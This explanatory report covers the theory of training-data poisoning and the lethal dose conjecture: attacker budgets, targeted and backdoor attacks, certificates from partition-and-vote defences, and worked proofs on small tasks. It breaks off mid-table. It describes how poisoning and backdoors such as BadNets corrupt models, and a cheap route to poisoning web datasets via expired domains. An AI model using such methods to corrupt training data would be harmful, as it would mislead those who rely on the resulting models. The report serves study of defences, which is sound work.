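# How much poisoned training data any learner can tolerate, and the lethal dose conjecture

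## Poisoned training data and what a guarantee against it says

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, deletes or alters some of a machine learning system's training data so that ordinary training produces a faulty model. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first known case was a 2006 attack on software that generates signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned malware detectors, image classifiers and language-processing systems.

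An attacker can cheaply poison training data drawn from the open web. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the dataset points to. For 400 million examples, that would be 40,000 (own calculation: 400,000,000 × 0.0001).

Whether 40,000 is a lot depends on the task. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if learning a task requires n clean examples, a learner trained on N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, whatever the defence.

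### Learners, changes and budgets

Wang and colleagues define a learner as a function that takes a finite training set D of labelled examples and returns a classifier f_D, which assigns a label f_D(x) to each input x. The definition deliberately covers everything that happens between the raw data and the prediction, such as discarding suspicious examples, training one or many networks, and having them vote. A defence against poisoning is therefore itself a learner, so a limit that holds for all learners holds for every possible defence.

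A learner normally receives a set D of N examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution. In a poisoning attack, an attacker changes D into another set D′ before the learner receives it. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, list the usual powers: with a budget of b, the attacker may replace up to b examples, flip up to b labels, add up to b examples, remove up to b, or remove up to b and then add up to b. Some attackers can't choose the labels. For example, someone who uploads malicious files to a threat-intelligence service controls the files, but antivirus software labels them. NIST treats this "clean-label" attacker as the realistic case in such settings. A guarantee against replacement also covers a clean-label attacker who only alters existing examples, because each alteration is a replacement.

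The poison budget is the number of training examples that the attacker may insert, remove or replace, and η is that number as a fraction of N. Researchers count the budget in two ways. Symmetric distance is the number of examples that appear in only one of the two sets, which equals the smallest number of insertions and removals that turn D into D′. An altered example counts as two, one for removing the original and one for inserting the altered version. Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that a flipped label counts as two for the same reason. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sets of equal size differ, so an altered example counts as one. It is undefined when the attacker changes the size of the set.

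The difference matters when comparing published numbers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi prove that for at least half of the test images, nine insertions or deletions cannot change the prediction. If the attacker instead alters pictures already in the training set, each alteration counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the same guarantee covers only four alterations (own calculation: a fifth would bring the total to 5 × 2 = 10). This factor of two doesn't affect the scaling laws in later sections, because they ignore constant factors.

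### What the attacker is after

An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse overall. In the spam attack of 2008, for example, the attackers wrote spam emails full of words that occur in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them began to reject legitimate messages. Ordinary accuracy checks reveal such widespread damage, and NIST names them as the usual way to detect it.

A targeted attack aims at one input. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data so that the bank's model approves his application. Such an attack can leave the model's overall accuracy unchanged, which is why *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes targeted attacks as harder to detect. The theory defines a targeted attacker as one who knows which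 test input matters before choosing the poison, while the learner does not know this.

That knowledge is worth a great deal, and the formulas show where the advantage comes from. Let D′ range over all training sets within the attacker's budget. Then

- untargeted error = the maximum over D′ of Pr[f_D′(x) is wrong], for a random test input x;
- targeted error = Pr[there is a D′ for which f_D′(x) is wrong], for a random test input x.

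In the upper line, the attacker must choose one poisoned set for all inputs, while in the lower line the attacker can choose a different set for each input x. Suppose that any one poisoned set can spoil only 1% of inputs, but that for each input, some poisoned set within the budget can spoil it. The untargeted error is then 1% and the targeted error is 100%. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) notes that the classic theory of malicious noise, which began with Leslie Valiant in 1985, concerns the untargeted error. The higher levels of poisoning it tolerates therefore do not carry over to targeted attacks, which are the subject of the lethal dose conjecture.

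Backdoor attacks require the attacker to alter test inputs as well as training data. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training examples and gives them a label of his choice. Later, he adds the same trigger to a test input. BadNets (2017), which made the method known, used a small patch on an image as the trigger. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, as the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) stresses, but misclassifies those that have it.

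A guarantee against training-set changes also applies to backdoor attacks. An image with a patch is one more input x, so if a certain number of poisoned examples cannot change the prediction for x, they cannot have installed a working backdoor for it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this reasoning offers protection only if the patch does not fool a model trained on clean data, since a patch that does would work without any poison.

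### The clean sample requirement and the lethal dose

For an input x₀ whose most likely label is y₀, the clean sample requirement, n, is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts y₀ with a fixed probability, such as 90%. Because n depends on the best possible learner, a particular network's learning curve gives only an upper bound. If the network needs 5,000 examples, n is at most 5,000.

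The guarantee also varies between inputs within the same task. Wang and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits. A "1" is easy to recognise after few examples, while "6", "8" and "9" look more like other digits and take longer to learn, so we should not expect all digits to be equally easy to attack. An average over all test images would hide these differences.

The conjecture admits only plausible learners, which may not favour one label in advance and so must get the answer from the training data. Without this restriction, a learner that always answers "0" would count. It needs no examples to be right on inputs whose label is 0, and no amount of poison can make it wrong on them, so for those inputs n would be zero and the tolerable amount of poison infinite.

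The lethal dose for x₀ is then the smallest poison budget with which an attacker can defeat every admissible learner on x₀, meaning that the right answer becomes no more likely than a blind guess. The attacker may tailor the poison to each learner, so a single attack need not defeat them all.

### Certificates

Research on attacks and defences seldom measures the lethal dose. Defences more often come with a certificate, which is a number k with a proof that no attacker who makes k or fewer changes to the training set can alter a given prediction. The user receives k along with the predicted label for x.

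The user computes k from the training set at hand, which may already contain poison. The guarantee still holds, because the number of changes between two training sets is the same in both directions. If the clean set lies within k changes of the set at hand, the learner would have given this input the same label if trained on the clean set.

Certificates understate a learner's true stability. Hanneke and colleagues define the optimal certificate as the largest fraction of the training examples that an attacker could replace without being able to change the prediction. Computing it would require training on every possible poisoned set, and there may be infinitely many, so practical methods prove a lower bound instead. The best-known method, partition and vote, trains separate models on disjoint blocks of the data and derives the bound from the winning label's margin of votes. A prediction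 certified against nine replacements may therefore survive ninety.

A certificate also does not guarantee that the label is right. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a learner that labels everything negative, which has arbitrarily large certificates but is wrong on every positive input. They study a stronger guarantee, under which the prediction is correct as long as the attacker has corrupted at most an η fraction of the data. This guarantee requires assuming that the true rule belongs to a class known beforehand, which nobody can check for photographs or text.

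For a learner that does work on clean data, the quantities fall into order:

certificate ≤ true stability ≤ lethal dose (roughly).

The left-hand inequality holds by definition. For the right-hand one, suppose a learner gets x₀ right from clean data and no attack as large as the lethal dose would change its answer. Then it would still be right after such an attack, which the definition of the lethal dose rules out. This inequality holds only roughly because training sets are random. With ten classes, a blind guess is right 10% of the time, so a deterministic learner can be both right and stable up to the lethal dose on at most 10% of the training sets it might have drawn (own calculation, from the definitions above).

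An experiment in which an attack breaks one network therefore does not establish the lethal dose, because another learner might have withstood the same attack. Setting an upper limit on the dose requires a proof that no learner can tolerate more. A single learner that reliably gives the right answer with a large certificate is enough to set a lower limit.

### Some notation

The conjecture and most related theorems describe growth rates. A quantity is O(N/n) if it is at most C·N/n for some constant C that does not depend on N or n. It is Θ(N/n) if it is also at least c·N/n for some other constant c > 0. Both N/(50n) and 50N/n are therefore Θ(N/n), even though they equal 20 and 50,000 when N/n = 1,000. A Θ bound describes how the tolerable number of poisoned examples grows with the training set, but it does not give a specific number to plan for.

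The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For example, a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5, and a biased coin might land heads with probability 0.6. No event has a larger difference in probability between the two coins, so their distance is 0.1. Identical distributions are at distance 0, and distributions that never produce the same outcome are at distance 1.

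VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line, which answer "yes" to every number from t upwards and "no" below, have d = 1. The input 3 gets "yes" when t = 2 and "no" when t = 4, but no threshold answers "yes" to 3 and "no" to 5, and the same is true of any other pair. Intervals, which answer "yes" between two endpoints and "no" elsewhere, have d = 2. They can label a pair of inputs in all four ways, but they cannot label three inputs "yes", "no", "yes" in increasing order. A more flexible class can fit the same data in more ways, so it generally takes more examples to rule out the wrong classifiers.

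### The question in numbers

Suppose that n = 1,000 clean examples suffice for some input and that the training set has N = 1,000,000 examples. Then N/n is 1,000, or 0.1% of the training set. Is the limit about 1,000 poisoned examples, or far more?

Suppose a learner must find the threshold above which inputs are labeled "yes" and below which they are labeled "no". The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the true threshold is 50, and the learner is asked for the label of 50.1. The right answer is "yes", but clean data settle it only once an example falls between 50 and 50.1. Each example has a one in a thousand chance of landing there, so this takes about 1,000 examples (own calculations throughout). In a training set of 1,000,000, about 1,000 examples lie in that gap. If an attacker relabels all of them as "no", the data look just as they would if the threshold were 50.1. The other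 999,000 examples are clean, but they fit both thresholds equally well, so a learner with no bias toward either can only guess the label of 50.1.

In other tasks, each clean example may carry a little evidence about the answer. The conjecture is that even then, when the learner uses all million examples, the clean ones cannot outweigh 10,000 poisoned ones, let alone 100,000.

If the lethal dose conjecture is right, the share of poisoned data that any learner can tolerate on an input that needs n clean examples is about 1/n, however large the training set grows. The attacker with the expired domains, who holds 0.01% of the data, would then reach that limit on any input that needs more than about 10,000 clean examples (own calculation: 1/0.0001 = 10,000, with the unknown constant set to one).

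## The conjecture stated exactly

Wang and colleagues' formal version of the conjecture specifies what the phrase "about N/n poisoned examples" leaves open: which learners the limit covers, what the attacker knows, and when an attack counts as a success. They describe a task by its inputs, its K possible labels, a distribution P, unknown to the learner, that generates the labelled examples, and a set F of plausible learners. They fix one input x₀ with most likely label y₀, and a threshold τ, such as 90%. The clean sample requirement, n, keeps its earlier definition, with τ as the required probability and F as the pool of learners.

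The conjecture is that for every training set size N and every learner f in F, there is a transformation T of training sets such that

- Pr[f_T(D)(x₀) = y₀] ≤ 1/K, and
- E[|T(D) − D|] ≤ Θ(1/n) · N.

Here D is a clean training set of N examples, T(D) is the poisoned version, and |T(D) − D| is the symmetric distance between them. In words, an attacker can always make y₀ no more likely than it would be under blind guessing, using at most C·N/n changes on average, for some constant C.

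### What the attacker knows and may do

The statement has the form "for every learner there is a transformation", so the attacker chooses T after the defender has chosen f, and T may also depend on x₀ and P. Because T acts on the training set that was drawn, the attacker sees every clean example before changing any. Someone who plants poisoned pages on the web knows much less, so a defence that withstands such a person at well over N/n poisoned examples does not contradict the conjecture.

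The attacker is also allowed to remove examples, which helps him more in some tasks than in others. In the threshold task with a true threshold of 50 and a question about the input 50.1, about 1,000 of the 1,000,000 training examples lie between the two. Relabelling those 1,000 examples takes 2,000 changes, because each flipped label counts as two. An attacker who can only insert could add 1,000 examples labelled "no" to the same gap. The gap then holds equal numbers of "yes" and "no", and a learner cannot tell which half is the poison. Being unable to remove examples therefore doesn't hurt the attacker in this task (own calculation), though it may hurt him a great deal in others.

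An attack succeeds when the probability of y₀ falls to 1/K. With two labels that is 50%, but with 1,000 labels it is 0.1%, a stricter standard than most real attackers would need to meet. With 1,000 labels, an attack that cut the probability of the right label from 99% to 5% would be disastrous for the user but would not count as a success. However, the attacker does not have to make the learner predict any particular wrong label.

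### The average budget and the hidden constant

The budget in the statement is an average over training sets, whereas a certificate assumes a fixed maximum, but the difference is small. By Markov's inequality, an attack that makes B changes on average makes more than 10B on at most one training set in ten. If the attacker leaves those sets unchanged, the attack never exceeds 10B changes, and the learner predicts y₀ with probability at most 1/K + 0.1 (own calculation). Many tasks don't need the factor of ten. For example, the number of examples in the threshold gap averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 32, so it exceeds 1,100 about once in a thousand training sets.

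The conjecture has content only if the same constant C works for all tasks, including those with n in the millions, because a suitable C trivially exists for any one task. If n = 1,000, for example, an attacker who replaces the entire training set makes 2N changes, which is 2,000 · N/n, so setting C to 2,000 would make the statement true of that task (own calculation).

C may depend on τ, since a higher τ requires more clean examples. In the threshold task, suppose a learner draws the line halfway between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" in its training set. With n clean examples, it classifies 50.1 correctly with probability roughly 1 − ½e^(−n/500), so it needs about 805 examples to be right 90% of the time and about 1,960 to be right 99% of the time (own calculation). C absorbs such differences as long as τ is neither so low that blind guessing reaches it nor so close to 1 that n grows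 without limit.

The conjecture adds a specific threshold to earlier theory. Gao and colleagues showed in 2021 that learners can withstand poisoning if the poisoned share of the data shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Under the conjecture, defence becomes impossible when the poisoned share reaches about 1/n. The two are consistent because n is fixed for a given input, so a shrinking share eventually drops below 1/n. If n = 1,000 and the attacker poisons √N examples, the poisoned share is 0.1% when N is one million, which is at the limit, and 0.01% when N is a hundred million (own calculation).

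### Why a limit near N/n seems natural

Wang and colleagues offer an intuition. Suppose a learner needs n examples to get a basic understanding of a task, and N/n of the N training examples are poisoned. A random draw of n examples then contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner cannot rely on getting n clean ones.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not prove the conjecture. About 37% of such draws contain no poison, since (1 − 1/n)^n is close to 1/e (own calculation). A draw with a poisoned example may still lead to the right answer if the other n − 1 examples outweigh it. Most importantly, a learner can use all N examples, not just n of them. It could look for patterns that emerge only from the whole set, which is why some simple tasks tolerate more poison than N/n. The intuition fits best where the right answer depends on a few rare examples, as in the threshold task.

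### One input at a time

Most of learning theory concerns average error over a distribution of test inputs. Wang and colleagues prefer a claim about each input, partly because inputs differ in difficulty, as the handwritten digits showed. Their other reason is that the distribution, average and minimum of the lethal dose can all be calculated from the doses for individual inputs, but those doses can't be recovered from the average.

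Averaging the number of clean examples needed across test inputs can be misleading. Suppose the training set has 1,000,000 examples, and half of the test inputs need 100 clean examples while the other half need 10,000. With the constant set to one, the lethal dose is 10,000 for the easy inputs and 100 for the difficult ones. The average requirement is 5,050 examples, which gives a dose of about 198 (own calculation). This is about twice the true dose for the difficult inputs and a fiftieth of the true dose for the easy ones.

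However, judging by a single input can make a poor learner look perfect. A learner that labels every photograph "cat" is always right about a given photograph of a cat, even though its average accuracy is poor because it is wrong about every dog.

### Which learners count

If F included the learner that always answers "cat", n would be zero for every input whose correct label is "cat", and the conjecture would fail for those inputs. F therefore has to exclude every learner that always gives the same label.

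Wang and colleagues do this by asking how a learner's predictions change when someone renames the classes. Suppose cats are labeled 0 and dogs 1, and a learner predicts 0 for a certain cat with probability 70%. If we swap the two labels throughout the training set, a learner that gets its answer from the data should now predict 1 for that cat with probability 70%. A learner that always predicts 0 fails this test because its prediction stays the same after the swap.

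The test also excludes some learners that do learn from data. For example, a learner that answers "cat" unless nearly all the relevant examples point to "dog" fails because it treats the labels unequally. Such caution can be sensible, since a bank might want a model that refuses a loan unless the evidence for approval is overwhelming. This kind of learner would tolerate considerably more poison from an attacker who can only insert examples. But a loan applicant who can also remove examples could replace all the relevant ones with exactly the data that a deserving applicant would have generated. A model that approves deserving applicants would then approve the attacker too. To escape the limit altogether, the model would have to refuse everyone in the attacker's position (own argument).

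A more serious difficulty is that Wang and colleagues define F anew for each task they analyse:

- In a task where each label belongs to exactly one input, a plausible learner's predictions must swap when two labels swap throughout the training set.
- In a task where the inputs have nothing to do with each other, the predictions for x₀ must swap when the labels swap on copies of x₀ alone.
- In a task where each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, the learner must favour the right label over a blind guess from the first example on, wherever the centres of the clouds lie, and may not favour any wrong one.

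These rules are not interchangeable. The threshold learner described earlier assumes that "yes" lies above "no", so it cannot reverse its predictions when we swap the two labels everywhere, and the rule for one-to-one tasks would exclude it. Under the rule for unrelated inputs, no plausible learner could do better than guess, so n would be infinite. The exact input 50.1 practically never occurs in the training set, so swapping labels on its copies changes nothing, and the learner would have to give both answers with equal probability (own argument).

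Applying the conjecture to a new task therefore requires first choosing F. The conjecture is false if F is wide enough to include a learner with the answer built in, and empty if F is too narrow to include any learner that can learn the task. Wang and colleagues say that F depends on the task but give no general method for choosing it, so the conjecture is precise in each of their examples but only partly formal as a claim about all tasks.

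Learning theorists usually avoid the problem by letting the task vary. For instance, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that for every learner there is a distribution on which poisoning does at least a certain amount of harm. Such a theorem can include the "cat" learner, because that learner is wrong on some distributions. But it leaves open whether the distribution at hand is one of the bad ones. The conjecture goes further, because it concerns every task and every input.

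### Prior knowledge

Much of a modern model's information about photographs comes from pretraining, which is earlier training on other data. The renaming test allows a learner to have information about which inputs belong together, but not about what their classes are called. Wang and colleagues illustrate the most favourable case with a perfect pretrained feature extractor, a network that places all photographs of the same class close together. The learner then only has to match labels to groups, and n grows with the number of classes. At the other extreme, where inputs share nothing, n grows with the number of distinct inputs. With ten classes and 10,000 distinct inputs, the tolerable share of poison would be about 1 in 10 in the favourable case and 1 in 10,000 in the other (own calculation, with constants set to one).

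A model pretrained on captioned photographs may already connect pictures of cats with the word "cat". It then needs no further examples, and if it ignores the later training data, poisoning those data cannot harm it. The renaming test excludes this model for the same reason it excludes the learner that always answers "cat", even though this model also classifies dogs well. The model may still be vulnerable if attackers can reach the captioned photographs, but then those photographs belong in the training set, and both N and n must include them (own argument).

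Because n refers to the best plausible learner, prior knowledge also makes the conjecture hard to refute by experiment. When a defence tolerates more poison than the apparent limit, someone can always reply that n must be smaller than people thought. Wang and colleagues make this argument about a defence based on nearest neighbours, which labels an image according to the most similar training images. It had tolerated far more poison on CIFAR-10 than partition and vote did, at least where low accuracy was acceptable. It measured similarity with a hand-designed description of the edges in an image, and when Wang and colleagues gave their base learners the same description, partition and vote became about as robust. The result supports their explanation in this case, but it also means that a proper test of the conjecture needs a task in which someone can prove what n is.

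### What the conjecture adds to what voting achieves

The paper's abstract sums up the conjecture by saying that a training set can tolerate "only Θ(N/n) poisoned samples". This means both that some learner survives about N/n poisoned examples and that no learner survives more. The formal statement contains only the second claim, the upper limit. To show that learners can reach this limit, Wang and colleagues rely on the certificate that Levine and Feizi had already proved for partition and vote.

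The argument requires that the base learner, when trained on n clean examples, predict y₀ more often than any other label, by a margin that doesn't shrink as n grows. If τ is above one half, the definition of n guarantees this. For example, a learner that is right 90% of the time predicts any one wrong label at most 10% of the time, so the margin is at least 0.8. With a τ of 40% and ten classes, a wrong label could win the vote (own calculation).

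In the threshold task, we can calculate both bounds in the scaling law. If we split 1,000,000 examples into blocks of 805, we get about 1,242 blocks, and about 90% of them vote for the right answer, which gives it a lead of about 994 votes. One insertion or removal can change the vote of only one block, which reduces the lead by two, so voting tolerates about 497 changes. An attacker can defeat every unbiased learner with about 1,000 insertions. The lethal dose for this input therefore lies between roughly 500 and 1,000 changes, compared with an N/n of about 1,242 (own calculation). The gap between the number of changes voting tolerates and the number an attacker needs could be much wider in a less convenient task, but the conjecture is that it never exceeds a fixed factor.

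### Reception since 2022

Wang and colleagues released the paper in August 2022 and published it at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, the same year. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or an explicit refutation of the general conjecture. Two of its authors, Wang and Feizi, still called it a conjecture a year later in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*. They used N/n as a rule of thumb for how many blocks a voting defence can have before it loses accuracy, and suggested estimating n by training single models on small fractions of the data. The rule does not depend on the conjecture, because it concerns accuracy on clean data and not the limit on poison.

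Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed discussion of the conjecture by outsiders in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, a study of untargeted attacks that only insert examples. They consider n a useful concept but object that it is usually unknown and hard to estimate, and that the hidden constants can make a big difference in practice. Both objections are fair and limit how useful the conjecture is for planning, but they don't bear on whether it is true.

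Suya and colleagues also argue that the conjecture is too pessimistic about the attacks they study, because an untargeted attacker must use one poisoned set for all inputs. They note that partition and vote with 500 blocks certifies no CIFAR-10 predictions against 250 poisoned examples (0.5% of the data), while the best untargeted attack they know of, with 3% poison, reduces an ordinary network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because even a unanimous vote of 500 blocks cannot certify more than about 250 changes, so the zero reflects the number of blocks and not the difficulty of the task (own calculation). Their main point is still right, and it agrees with the formal statement, which concerns an attacker who picks one input.

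The formal statement doesn't address which poisoned examples an attacker can use, and another of their experiments varied this. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and let the attacker use pixel values beyond the normal range of 0 to 1. Poisoning raised the error by 2.2 percentage points within the normal range, by 3.1 points when values could go up to 2, and by 4.4 points when they could go up to 3. The clean images and n stayed the same throughout, so Suya and colleagues conclude that vulnerability can change while n does not. This is only a hint about the conjecture, since a better learner could discard images with impossible pixel values, and a factor of two would fit within the constant anyway. But it suggests that where attackers can submit only certain kinds of data, the true limit may be higher than n alone would predict.

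## Two small tasks in which the limit can be proved

Wang and colleagues analyse two artificial tasks in which we can calculate n. Both have finitely many inputs and no errors in the clean labels. For each task, one lemma gives a minimum number of clean examples that every plausible learner needs, and another describes an attack that makes every plausible learner fail.

### Matching inputs to labels

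The first task, bijection uncovering, has K inputs and K labels, and each label belongs to exactly one input. The learner is given this fact but not the matching between inputs and labels. Each clean training example pairs an input, chosen uniformly at random, with its correct label. A plausible learner must follow the renaming rule, so swapping two labels throughout the training set also swaps them in its predictions.

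To see how many clean examples this takes, let x₀ be the target with label y₀, and let x₁ be any other input, with label y₁. Suppose that a training set of n examples happens to contain neither input. Then neither label occurs in it, so swapping y₀ and y₁ changes nothing. The renaming rule now forces the learner to predict both with equal probability, so it is right at most half the time. A single example misses both inputs with probability 1 − 2/K, which gives

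Pr[wrong] ≥ ½ · (1 − 2/K)^n.

A learner that is right with probability τ therefore needs n ≥ ln(2 − 2τ) / ln(1 − 2/K) examples. For K = 100 and τ = 0.9, this bound is ln 0.2 / ln 0.98 ≈ 79.7, so every plausible learner needs at least 80.

The attack uses the same rule. A learner trained on N clean examples predicts each of the K labels with some probability. If y₀ gets 1/K or less, the attacker doesn't need to change anything. Otherwise some other label, y₁, must get less than 1/K, because the probabilities add up to 1. The attacker swaps y₀ and y₁ throughout the training set, and the learner now predicts y₀ with the probability that y₁ had before, which is less than 1/K.

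No filter can detect this attack, because the poisoned set looks exactly like clean data from a world in which x₀ has label y₁ and x₁ has label y₀.

About N/K examples carry each label, so the swap changes 2N/K examples on average. With K = 100, that is 2% of the data, or 20,000 examples out of a million. Wang and colleagues measure the size of an attack by symmetric distance, which makes this one 4N/K, or 40,000 changes. They give it as 2N/K, but the error affects only the constant.

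The attacker has to change the data for two classes, because he must make x₀ indistinguishable from a second input. If he only deleted the 10,000 or so copies of x₀, the other 99 inputs would still be there with their labels, and the learner could find y₀ by elimination (own argument).

### The learner that the proof still needs

These two lemmas do not quite prove the conjecture for this task. The conjecture allows the attacker C·N/n changes, so a larger n means a smaller allowance. The lemma on clean data shows only that n is at least 80. If n were 10,000, then N/n would be 100, and an attack with 40,000 changes would use far more than the conjecture allows. The proof also needs an upper limit on n, which means finding a learner that succeeds with a number of examples proportional to K. Wang and colleagues don't supply this limit, but it is easy to derive. The argument and calculations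 in the rest of this subsection are this report's own.

Consider a learner that memorises if it can and guesses if it can't. If x₀ occurs in the training set, the learner predicts the label that most often accompanies it, and if not, it picks one of the K labels at random. It treats all labels alike, so it is plausible. On clean data it is wrong only if x₀ is missing and the guess fails, which happens with probability

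(1 − 1/K)^n · (1 − 1/K) = (1 − 1/K)^(n+1).

For K = 100, this falls below 10% at n = 229.

Guessing only among labels that have not yet appeared is slightly better. If U inputs are missing, the learner guesses each one's label correctly with probability 1/U, so on average it guesses one of the 100 inputs correctly. As long as some input is almost certainly missing, the learner is therefore right about x₀ with probability 1 − 0.99^n + 0.01, which reaches 90% at n = 220. No plausible learner can do better, because the renaming rule requires equal probabilities for all labels that have not appeared. So n is exactly 220, almost three times the lemma's lower bound.

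With a million training examples, N/n is about 4,545, and the attack's 40,000 changes are 8.8 times that. The ratio stays below 10 for every K because n is never much more than 2.3K. A single constant therefore works for every task in the family at τ = 0.9, as the conjecture requires.

Suppose the learner chooses the one-to-one matching that agrees with the most training examples. The true matching agrees with all of a million clean examples. Any other matching gets at least two inputs wrong, so it agrees with at least about 20,000 fewer. Each insertion or removal reduces this lead by at most one, so the learner stays right until the attacker has made about 20,000 changes. The lethal dose is therefore between roughly 20,000 and 40,000 changes.

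### Memorising unrelated inputs

In the second task, instance memorisation, there are m equally frequent inputs and K labels, and one input's label gives no information about any other's. Swapping two labels on the copies of x₀ alone must swap the same two labels in a plausible learner's predictions for x₀.

This task resembles a model that Feldman (2019) uses in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* to explain why neural networks memorise their training labels. In an extended version of his model, each input stands for a group of similar ones, such as photographs of one species of bird from one angle, so the copies of x₀ need not be identical. Feldman argues that image and text collections contain many such groups, of very unequal sizes, and that a learner often cannot predict a group's label until it has seen a member.

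If x₀ is missing from the training set, swapping labels on its copies changes nothing, whichever two labels we pick. The learner must then predict all K labels with equal probability, so

Pr[right] ≤ 1 − (1 − 1/m)^n · (1 − 1/K).

With m = 1,000, K = 10 and τ = 0.9, this requires 0.999^n ≤ 0.1/0.9, so n ≥ 2,197. This lemma also gives only a lower bound, but the learner that memorises or guesses is right with exactly the probability on the right-hand side, so n is exactly 2,197 (own calculation).

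The attacker deletes every copy of x₀. On average that takes N/m removals, which is 1,000 out of a million examples, or 0.1%. Every plausible learner then gives the right label a probability of exactly 1/K. Unlike the label swap, this attack doesn't need to be tailored to the learner. It is also very easy to detect, since the probability that a clean set of a million examples would lack x₀ is only about e^(−1000). But detecting it doesn't help the learner, because the remaining data contain no information about the label of x₀.

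We can calculate the lethal dose itself in this task. Suppose the learner predicts the most common label among the copies of x₀, and there are 1,000 clean copies. Each insertion or removal reduces the right label's lead by at most one, so the learner still predicts correctly after any 999 changes, while 1,000 removals make every plausible learner fail. The lethal dose is therefore 1,000, compared with an N/n of about 455 (own calculation). Hanneke and colleagues' theorem on targeted attacks gives a similar threshold for the two-label version, in which d = m. The worst-case error is proportional to dη, so it becomes substantial once η is near 1/m.

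### An attacker who can only insert

The insertion attack from the threshold task also works in the memorisation task. For each genuine copy of x₀, the attacker adds one copy with a fixed wrong label y₁. After about N/m insertions, x₀ appears equally often with each label, so a plausible learner is right at most half the time.

The idea is much older than the conjecture. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li construct two possible truths and two attackers so that the learner sees the same data either way. The truths differ only on rare inputs with total probability ε, and the attacker makes contradicting examples of these inputs as frequent as genuine ones. The contradicting examples then make up a share ε/(1 + ε) of the data. For ε = 1/1,000, this is 1/1,001, the same share as 1,000 examples added to a training set of 1,000,000 (own calculation).

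In bijection uncovering, the attacker has to add mislabeled copies of both x₀ and x₁. If he only adds copies of x₀ labeled y₁, the learner can still tell from the genuine copies of x₁ that y₁ belongs to x₁. If he also adds copies of x₁ labeled y₀, swapping the two labels leaves the training set unchanged, so the learner can again do no better than a coin flip. This takes about 2N/K insertions, or 20,000 in the example (own argument).

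A coin flip is still more accurate than a blind guess among K labels, and how much further the attacker can lower accuracy depends on how the learner treats contradictory examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies two-label learners that ignore such examples, meaning that adding the same input once with each label never affects the result. Against such a learner, inserting one contradicting copy has the same effect as removing a genuine example, and inserting two has the same effect as changing its label. If we extend the rule to ten labels, 1,000 contradicting copies of x₀ cancel all the genuine ones, and the learner is right only 10% of the time (own argument).

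A learner that uses contradictions can do better. Suppose it expects about 1,000 copies of x₀ and picks at random among all labels that appear with at least 500 of them. The right label always qualifies, because the attacker can't remove anything. To push its probability down to 1/K, the attacker must get every wrong label to 500 copies. That takes 4,500 insertions with ten labels but 499,500 with 1,000 labels, even though n is still only about 2,300. Because no fixed constant covers that growth, an attacker who can only insert can't meet the conjecture's strict standard of success, a probability of 1/K, with on the order of N/n insertions, but can reduce the learner to a coin flip with N/m insertions for any number of labels (own argument).

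Blanc and colleagues also find that letting the attacker choose which examples to corrupt can matter far more when learners must run in a reasonable time. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they construct tasks in which fast learners tolerate more poison, by as large a factor as desired, if the attacker can't choose which genuine examples to overwrite. These tasks are artificial, and the result doesn't contradict the lethal dose conjecture, because the gap depends on limited computing time and the conjecture allows unlimited time.

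### Why the two numbers move together

In both tasks, the evidence about x₀ is concentrated in a small share p of the data. In the memorisation task, p is 1/m, the share of examples that show x₀. A learner with clean data needs to see one of these examples, which takes about 1/p examples on average and about 2.2/p for 90% reliability. An attacker only has to counteract the pN such examples in the training set. Halving p doubles the number of clean examples the learner needs and halves the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs, so the product of the two stays proportional to N, as the conjecture predicts.

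Bijection uncovering is slightly more complicated, because examples of other inputs also help by elimination. But elimination identifies y₀ for certain only once all 99 other labels have appeared, which takes about 518 examples on average (own calculation: 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/99)). By then a learner has usually seen x₀ itself, so elimination hardly lowers n. Elimination works reliably in a training set of a million examples, but the attacker can block it by corrupting the examples of one more input, which only doubles the number he has to corrupt.

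The proofs depend on identifying the few examples that matter. In many tasks, every example provides a little evidence. For instance, each class may form a bell-shaped cloud whose centre the learner has to estimate. The attacker then has no short list of examples to delete or contradict, and a proof requires measuring how far apart two whole distributions are.

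## The general argument from two distributions that look alike

The label swap in bijection uncovering works because the poisoned set could have been clean data from a different distribution. Wang and colleagues generalize this idea. Suppose the task allows two distributions of labelled examples, U and V, and the right answer for x₀ is "yes" under U and "no" under V. If an attacker can make data from U look like data from V, any learner that answers correctly on data from V will also answer "no" on the poisoned data from U, which is wrong. A learner can avoid this mistake only by answering wrongly on clean data from V.

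The number of examples the attacker must change depends on δ, the total variation distance between U and V. This distance also limits how quickly a learner can tell U from V using clean data. If both limits were tight, the conjecture would follow.

### Pairing the examples

Suppose that training examples come in only three kinds, A, B and C:

| Kind | Share under U | Share under V | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
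| A | 50.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| B | 30.0% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
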